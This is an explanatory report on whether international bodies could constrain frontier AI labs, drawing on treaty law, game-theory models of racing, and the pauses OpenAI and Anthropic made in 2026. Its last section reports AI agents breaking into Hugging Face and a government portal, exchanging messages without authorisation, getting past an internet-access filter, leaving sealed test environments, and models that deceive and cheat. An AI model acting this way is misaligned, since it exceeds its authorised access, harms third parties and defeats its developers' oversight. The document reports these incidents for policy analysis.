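# Whether international bodies can constrain frontier AI labs in ways the labs cannot constrain themselves

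## Frontier labs, international bodies and what it means to constrain a lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Within the law, each lab decides how fast to build, what dangers to test for and when to release a model. Some of the people who run these companies think this is no longer enough. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American lab, called for binding regulation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* because he thinks the dangers have already arrived. His main evidence is the threat the newest models pose to cybersecurity, and he believes biological risks may soon follow.

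Others want international bodies to set some of the rules. In September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution for frontier AI. Its value depends on what it could do that the labs cannot do for themselves and that a single government could not do with ordinary law.

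### The labs and how they govern themselves

Which models count as the "most capable of their day" keeps changing, so legislators who want to regulate the labs have to set a fixed threshold. California set one in a 2025 law, SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million are classed as "large". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five are American or American-owned (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London), and so is Elon Musk's xAI. The best-known labs elsewhere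 are Mistral AI in France and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China.

Internal governance is everything a lab uses to restrain itself. Before the lab decides whether to release a new model, a safety team tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make pathogens. The team compares the results with the lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards the lab promises to have in place. Senior executives then decide whether to release the model, release it in a restricted form or hold it back. A board of directors can replace the executives.

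Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei describes as an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. He thinks AI companies need more separation of power than private firms usually have, and that the industry should go further than the Trust. In most labs, the people who decide whether to delay are also accountable for the lost revenue.

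### Four kinds of international body

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines an intergovernmental organisation as a formal entity that rests on an international agreement, has at least three members (sometimes two), and has at least one organ with a will distinct from that of its members. The last condition separates an organisation from a meeting of governments. International bodies, which differ greatly in power, also include looser arrangements such as the network that national AI safety institutes agreed to form in 2024.

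The weakest kind is a forum, where governments talk, sometimes with companies present, and issue declarations. In November 2026 the French president convened one by video link. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a common text on independent evaluation and ways to interrupt a model. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

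A standard-setter writes rules for others to adopt, and it can have influence without enforcement powers of its own. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel, and states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that states could similarly refuse AI imports from uncertified countries.

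An inspectorate has the right to check. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues rank types of checks by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In the middle, bodies such as ICAO examine whether a country has adopted the right regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The most intrusive would be international inspection of large data centres. The more intrusive the check, the harder it is to get states to agree to it. Even a full inspectorate may lack the means to act on what it finds, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the IAEA's trouble with enforcement among the common objections to an "IAEA for AI".

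A supranational regulator can give orders to companies directly and fine them if they disobey. The European Union, with its AI Act, is the main example in this field.

Proposals often mix these kinds. The institution the 22 leaders had in mind would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. It would therefore be a standard-setter and a forum, perhaps with some of an inspectorate's powers. Three of the four institutions Ho and colleagues sketch would not constrain labs at all. One would build scientific consensus, one would spread access to AI and one would do safety research. Only the fourth, the "Advanced AI Governance Organization", would set standards and possibly monitor compliance.

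### How a treaty reaches a company

Most international bodies cannot give a company an order, because treaties bind states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, and a party as a state that has consented to be bound by the treaty and for which it is in force, so a company cannot be a party. Parties must carry out the treaty in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27). A state that has not consented acquires no obligations (Article 34).

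A treaty on AI would therefore normally work in two steps. States promise one another that something will not happen on their territory, and each state then passes a law that forbids its companies to do it. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. Its Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. The party must back the prohibition with criminal law, set up a National Authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate (the OPCW), and tell the OPCW what measures it has taken. A chemical company that breaks the ban answers to a national court, and the OPCW takes up the matter with the government.

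International plans for AI also work through national governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty in which each party undertakes to prevent the development of superintelligent AI within its borders. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) summarises a proposal for an International AI Organisation that would certify states and help them meet its standards through their own regulators. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the only AI treaty that creates legal obligations, sets out principles that parties put into effect through domestic law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the convention also lets parties choose how to treat the private sector.

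The route can fail in two ways. A state may sign but then fail to legislate or enforce, in which case the body has a complaint against that government. Or a lab may be based in a state that never signed, or move work there, a problem known as leakage, and the body then has no complaint against anyone.

Some international arrangements address labs directly rather than through national governments, but they are either voluntary or limited in reach. The G7's Hiroshima Process, a 2023 initiative of seven large economies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers. Companies can publish reports on how they follow the code, but it does not bind them. EU law does bind companies directly, but only because the member states had already given the necessary powers to common institutions. No comparable institution covers the United States and China.

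### What "constrain" means

A body that constrains a lab might do any of four things, and it might do one of them well and the rest badly. It might bind the lab's rivals at the same time, so that the lab does not fall behind by showing restraint. It might produce information that outsiders, including governments hostile to the lab's home country, can trust. It might punish breaches. It might also keep a rule in force after the lab's leaders change or the rule becomes burdensome to follow.

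For each function, the test is whether the lab could perform it alone and whether one national government could. An international body deserves credit only for what neither could do. Existing institutions should be compared with other existing institutions, and proposed designs with other proposed designs. Setting an ideal treaty against national law as enacted, or an ideal national licensing agency against the United Nations as it is, would bias the result.

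To see how the test works, suppose a lab finishes training a model and its safety team finds that the model is better at breaking into computer systems than the lab's safeguards can handle. The executives delay the model's release by three months.

#### Binding rivals

The lab needs nobody's permission to wait, but it cannot make its competitors wait, and they can spend the three months winning over its customers and staff. Several labs could promise one another the same delay, but that promise would rest on goodwill. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026 also rests on goodwill, because its safety measures are voluntary and it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

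The right government could go much further on its own. Amodei wants the United States to regulate AI models the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Outside assessors would test every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block a release. Such a law could constrain all the American labs at once, and presumably foreign labs that want to sell in America. The French government is in a much weaker position, because a French limit on training could stop Mistral AI while every larger rival carried on.

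Even an American law would not apply to training in China. How much that matters depends on the size of the American lead, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) takes to be about seven months. If every American lab paused training for three months and the Chinese labs kept up their pace, the lead would fall to about four months. A second three-month pause would cut it to about one month, and a third would put China ahead.

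This arithmetic is rough, because a lab that only postpones a release can keep training and loses sales rather than capability, and Chinese labs might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. Still, on these numbers, national law could impose one short delay without ending the American lead, and the case for an international rule gets stronger the longer the restraint lasts. Ho and colleagues see a need for international institutions when states have reasons to undercut one another's regulation, as they do here.

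#### Information that outsiders can trust

When a lab announces that its model is too dangerous to release, outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is true. The model may be unfinished, or the lab may be using the delay to train the next one. The lab can publish its test results and invite assessors, but it chooses the assessors and what they see.

A government can compel disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send a state office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, according to the CalMatters digest of the bill. This matters because a company may be using a model internally that the public cannot use. But the summaries are confidential, so an official in Beijing cannot read them and has little reason to trust a California official's account of what they contain.

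*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats verification as essential to enforcing both domestic law and international agreements. The two differ in who needs convincing. Amodei made a similar point to the UN Security Council in September 2026 when he asked for systems that would let states check one another's commitments, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

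Two governments could inspect each other's data centres under a bilateral agreement, without a standing organisation. However, Ho and colleagues note that states may fear inspections would reveal their secrets to adversaries. A neutral inspectorate has an advantage if governments are more willing to admit its staff than a rival's.

#### Punishing a breach

Suppose the lab gives up after five weeks because a competitor has released something better. The board can dismiss the executives if it disagrees with them, but if it agrees, nobody else inside the company can impose a penalty.

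California can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. That is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Legislators could raise the amount or give a regulator the power to block a release, as Amodei proposes.

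An international body would usually have no such power over the company. It could find that a government had failed to control its lab, and other governments would then have to respond, perhaps with sanctions or by taking the matter to the Security Council. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party's serious breach of a treaty radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend the treaty for itself. In a race between labs, one lab restarting early could therefore let every other government suspend the treaty.

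The remaining case for international action is a government that shields its own lab, since its law will not punish the lab. Even then, other states can act without a common body, for example by refusing to sell the lab chips. An international body's finding would mainly help them agree that a breach had occurred and act together.

#### Lasting

A policy of delaying whenever test results warrant it is harder to maintain than a single three-month delay, because it has to last through new chief executives, new investors and stronger rivals. A safety framework is weak in this respect, because the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Amodei regards this as partly a merit. He reports that a company with a rigid list of requirements can easily spend nearly all its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, and he thinks voluntary policies are much easier to correct than legislation.

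National rules are harder to change, but a new administration can redirect the agency that applies them. The US AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, was given a new name and a different mission in June 2025.

Treaties are more durable on paper. A state can leave only as the treaty allows or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no provision for leaving, a state normally has no right to leave, and where the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply one, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. For a treaty that capped the compute used in training, Finke recommends four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A government that gave notice on the first day of a three-month delay would still be legally bound to comply on the last day, but it might not. Finke assumes that the parties could not physically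 halt one another's AI development, in which case a great power's main reason to comply would be the damage to its reputation if it broke the agreement.

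## What models of competition predict when labs act alone or under a common rule

Whether a lab keeps a promise to slow down depends partly on what it would gain by breaking the promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to analyze that incentive. A game sets out the players, their options and each player's payoff for every combination of options. The payoffs in the first game below are illustrative, so the game shows how competitive pressure works but not how strong it is.

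### Two labs and a penalty

Suppose two equally advanced labs each choose to race or to pace, which means slowing down so that safety work can keep up. The payoffs cover everything the labs care about, including revenue, reputation and the risk of a disaster.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

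If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 9 by racing and 6 by pacing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by pacing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B, which faces the same payoffs, races too. Each gets 3, although each would have gotten 6 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because a lab that believes its rival's promise can still gain 3 by breaking its own.

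A body that penalises racing would change these payoffs. If it catches a racing lab with probability p, and the penalty lowers that lab's payoff by F, racing yields pF less on average. Against a rival that paces, racing yields 9 − pF and pacing yields 6, so pacing is better if pF is more than 3. Against a rival that races, racing yields 3 − pF and pacing yields 1, so pacing is better if pF is more than 2. If pF is more than 3, each lab therefore does best by pacing whatever the other does. If pF is between 2 and 3, each lab does best by doing the opposite of its rival, and the likely result is that one races while the other paces.

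If inspectors catch one racing lab in four (p = 0.25), the penalty F has to exceed 12 to deter racing. A lab that races alone earns only 9, so taking away everything it earned would not be enough. F has to exceed 6 if inspectors catch one in two, and 30 if they catch one in ten. False alarms raise the required penalty, because only the difference between a racing lab's and a pacing lab's chances of being penalised deters racing. If inspectors penalise a pacing lab by mistake 5% of the time, F has to exceed 15 at p = 0.25.

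Nothing so far requires an international body. If both labs operated in one country, its government could supply both the inspectors and the penalty.

### A lab outside the rule

Suppose a third lab, C, operates in a country that has not adopted the rule. C races, takes customers from A and B, and creates risks that they share. Pacing together is now worth 2 each to A and B instead of 6. Suppose they would still get 3 each if they both raced, because they would keep up with C. The penalty may stop either of them from racing alone, but both would do better if they quit the rule together, so they would have good reason to ask their governments to repeal it.

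The rule could survive a weaker outsider. If C lowered A's and B's payoffs from pacing by only 1 each, pacing would still be worth 5 to each of them, and they would want to keep the rule. With these numbers, they would keep it unless an outsider lowered each of their payoffs by more than 3. A rule therefore needs to include the labs that could do that much damage, and there may be only one or two of them.

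Leakage makes the problem worse because the rule can strengthen those outside it. If A moves its training to C's country, it escapes the expected penalty, so a higher penalty at home gives it more reason to move. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists relocation to avoid stricter rules among the problems that countries find harder to address without strong international coordination. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, thought that AI companies could generally relocate easily, so national regulation might lead countries to compete over rules instead of making development more responsible. Relocation is probably harder for a lab that depends on a few enormous data centres, but it can still build its next one abroad.

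Governments could try to bring in an outsider with trade penalties or incentives. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no enforcer if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards for technological leadership are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes.

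### Cooperation without an enforcer

Labs might also cooperate without anyone to punish them. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five things that help. A company is more likely to develop AI responsibly if it trusts its rivals to do the same and everyone gains a lot when they all do. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only responsible one, gains little by exploiting a responsible rival, and expects to suffer if everybody cuts corners.

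In the two-lab game, trust alone does not stop labs from racing, because racing has the higher payoff even against a rival that is certain to pace. Trust matters a great deal if customers and courts penalize careless labs enough to cut the payoff from racing against a pacing rival from 9 to 5. Each lab then does best by copying the other, and will pace if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace. Askell and colleagues see market pressure, liability law and regulation as ways of changing payoffs like this. They also point out that being first may not be worth much, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research, and labs would then have less reason to race.

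Modeling competition as a game played only once can make cooperation look harder than it is. Suppose the two labs choose again every quarter, and each paces as long as the other does but races forever after a breach. A lab that breaks the agreement gains 3 this quarter, then loses 3 in every later quarter, when it gets 3 instead of 6. If it values each quarter at a fraction d of the one before, it does no better by breaking the agreement as long as d is at least 0.5. If the rival takes two quarters to notice, d has to be at least 0.71, and if it takes a year, 0.84.

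Most companies value next quarter's profits at much more than half of this quarter's. But d also has to reflect the chance that the race will end before the other lab can respond. A lab that thinks it is one training run away from a decisive lead has little to fear from retaliation. Askell and her co-authors similarly argue that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once.

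*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies repeated choices in much more detail. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit, and no government intervenes.

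The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety improves at half the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate, suitably averaged over a race, is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing. If it is above 1, pacing is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and always racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are stable.

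At a rate of 0.9, for instance, both firms would be better off if both paced. Yet a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. In this middle range, an international body might be able to help without fining anyone, by getting the firms to slow down at the same time and showing each that the other had done so.

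The firms also have to see what their rivals are doing. A lab that can keep a new model secret before deploying it can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the period of secrecy is short enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises a similar concern about agreements between states. A country that discovers a breach can leave the agreement too, but it may need time to catch up if the other side has prepared in secret.

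Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the danger and agree about it, which is not true of the people who run today's labs. In their model, a lab that thinks the risk is low will race even if the risk is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even players who take the danger seriously can have reason to race. If a lab faces the same chance of total loss whether it moves or waits for its rival to move, waiting doesn't protect it, so it may as well try to win.

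### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

Fudenberg and Koh's results favour openness about progress, but an older model suggests that openness can be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

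The table gives the probability of a disaster under their formulas when e is 1 and μ is 2. At these values, differences in capability can be up to twice as large as differences in safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row of the table. With two teams, more information also raises the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team only has to cut safety enough to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the team be completely safe. More teams make it more likely that one is close behind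 the leader.

Both findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If enmity is low and capability matters little, publishing everyone's capability can make the race safer. With two teams, and with enmity (e) and the importance of capability (μ) both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

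The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their main example, which has two states and high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only if a lead of 0.1 gives the leading state at least about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, the benefit of public information is greater, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

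Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how both knowledge and uncertainty about a rival's progress can intensify a race. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw how close the contest was, and the space race began. The Soviet leadership boasted about its missile arsenal but did not show it, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases are only weak evidence for the theory because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

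These models differ from Fudenberg and Koh's on openness because labs use the information differently in them. In a one-time race, a lab that learns about a rival's progress can use that knowledge only to decide how careful to be. When labs have agreed to limit their speed, they can use it to check that the others are complying. A law that made labs publish their capabilities but did not limit their speed could therefore make close rivals less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when a player might break out and try to win, less stable.

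### How much a common rule might slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Reaching the end of the period sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three.

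When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets the pace in the labs' joint interest, it lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. If the rule can extend the period by at most 12 months, the probability falls only to 47%.

The gap arises because a racing lab demands much more safety in exchange for a month's delay than labs under a common rule do. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total of about 1.39. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025, which makes up for the wait for their profits. A racing lab accepts only if the total falls by at least 0.083, which would cut a 75% probability by about two percentage points. It demands more because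 it bears only a third of the risk its own research creates, and because it could lose the prize to a rival. If one lab adopts the common pace by itself, the others slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In the model, if every lab had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the labs would offset some of the benefit by racing harder. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the probability to about 4%.

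Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of commercial competition so that the labs in the model would race at that speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts or evidence that real labs are racing that hard. The model also assumes that safety research makes later AI models less dangerous. Without that assumption, extra months only prolong the exposure to risk, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

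The two-lab game is just as sensitive to its payoffs. If racing together were worth 7 to each lab, perhaps because faster progress brought large profits at little risk, a rule that made them pace would leave both worse off. The models discussed here do not measure what labs or governments would actually gain or lose, and they cannot show that anyone could catch one cheat in four or impose a penalty large enough to deter cheating.

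### Whether American law would be enough

Gan's common rule covers the labs of one country but not their foreign rivals. Since most of the leading labs are American, Congress could in principle impose such a rule without a treaty. A national rule would also avoid drawbacks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* associates with international coordination, including long negotiations and less room for countries to try different rules.

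Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model offers some support for this view. In their public race, the further ahead the leader is of its nearest rival, the more safety precautions it can take without losing its lead. Two American labs may be almost level, so neither can take many precautions without falling behind. A law that bound all the American labs would make the nearest unbound rival a Chinese lab, which is probably further behind. But enmity between the two countries may be greater than enmity between American companies, which would cancel some of the benefit. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, also gives some reason for optimism. If the state that is behind is not very capable, or the two states are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not deploy the technology unless it catches up.

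But slowing down lets a Chinese lab catch up. If American labs had the seven-month lead that Finke assumes and took 12 months longer to finish Gan's takeoff period, they would finish about five months after a Chinese lab that kept to its previous pace. Under the 69-month rule, they would finish more than three and a half years after it. Mint reports the objection that neither the United States nor China could keep up a pause because each is desperate not to fall behind. That objection is therefore strongest against long delays.

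The seven-month estimate is based on public models, so it misses any that labs on either side have not released. A country can also be seven months behind in general ability but much closer in a specific ability that worries regulators, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

Open-weight models raise a separate difficulty because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can download and run them, and no government can recall them afterwards. If the best open-weight models are six months behind, a law that keeps a dangerous American model off the market gives defenders about six months before something similar is freely available. This lag matters even if no foreign lab ever takes the lead. Publishing research findings could also reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, if all the labs published their findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule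 because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

The models of competition support a rule covering both the United States and China for delays of a year or more, but they do not show that such a rule needs a standing international organisation.

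## What labs have done to restrain themselves, and where they stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down unilaterally several times in 2026, even though in the simplest model of competition a lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Their conduct gives a rough idea of how much a lab will give up when no law or agreement requires it. The evidence is biased, since outsiders mostly hear about the pauses that labs choose to announce.

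### Delays that no rule required

OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its newest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

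The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

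Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

Two other delays at Anthropic lasted longer. The company held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft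 and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, reports that no incident triggered the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work is not good enough by January. The company is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse.

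In every case the lab itself decided when to stop and what would let it start again.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the top American labs seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or Chinese labs by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese labs. If those estimates are right, Anthropic gave up something valuable.

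These delays contradict the two-lab game only if the labs would have gained more by racing. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, doubts they would have. In a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the labs face enormous product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He thought that giving up some power for reliability made commercial sense after the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, a lab will stop pausing once a pause costs more than it saves. His explanation fits OpenAI's pauses, which came after something had gone wrong. It fits Anthropic's six-week delay less well, although a company about to sell shares has a commercial reason to guard its most valuable property.

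Outsiders also have to take the length of the delay on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The best evidence of a delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which it told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A company takes a legal risk under American securities law if it makes a false statement in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes there was a delay. The prospectus does not establish how long the delay lasted or what Anthropic's engineers did in the meantime. The company released two other models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

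### What the labs failed to contain

A lab can hold back a system only while it controls that system. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find out until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorisation. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

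Even the investigators OpenAI invited had trouble reconstructing what happened. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team had two days on site at first and six in all. It had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Anthropic had this problem too. Its models reached the open internet from test environments that the company believed it had sealed, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet.

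In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the July attack had happened to it. The attack did very little economic harm, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He is extrapolating from how fast models are improving.

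The attack shows that a rule requiring a lab to stop when it finds a danger, whether voluntary or not, cannot work until the lab notices the danger. OpenAI had not authorised the attack and did not notice it for days. A treaty banning such attacks would have prevented this one only if it had also led to better containment or closer monitoring. An outside authority could more easily have changed what OpenAI did once it knew.

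OpenAI learned in August that its agents had breached Australia's Medicare portal, and told the Australian government on 10 September. It may have needed some of that time to work out what had happened. But warning a victim quickly doesn't put a lab behind its rivals, so competitive pressure is a poor explanation for the delay. A national law with a reporting deadline would address this problem, although Australia would have to rely on American enforcement if OpenAI ignored an Australian law.

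### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, perhaps the strongest public commitment to pausing from any lab. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026), so its restraint now depends on what its rivals are doing.

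Anthropic continued to restrain itself. It began holding back Mythos in the same month, and nine months later it announced the six-week delay. But it was free to decide otherwise both times. Rivals can factor a firm promise into their plans, but they learn about a discretionary delay only when the company announces it. A discretionary delay is therefore much less useful than a promise when each lab will slow down only if it expects the others to.

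In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify it, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). It wanted the agreement to include well-resourced labs in several countries. Tech Trenches calls this a pledge that the company will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. Anthropic may instead have been stating what it would do under an agreement that it had no means of getting the other labs to join.

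### What Amodei asks of others

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

By September Amodei wanted to slow down immediately. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He believed this self-improvement had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave. Today's models deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use extra time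 to study these failures.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic can take only the first alone. That step is to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. In the second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

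Amodei writes that an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is roughly nine to seventeen times as long as the delay Anthropic announced in November. The company could repeat its delay, but by Amodei's estimate of the gap between American labs, it would fall behind the leading labs long before the delays added up to a year.

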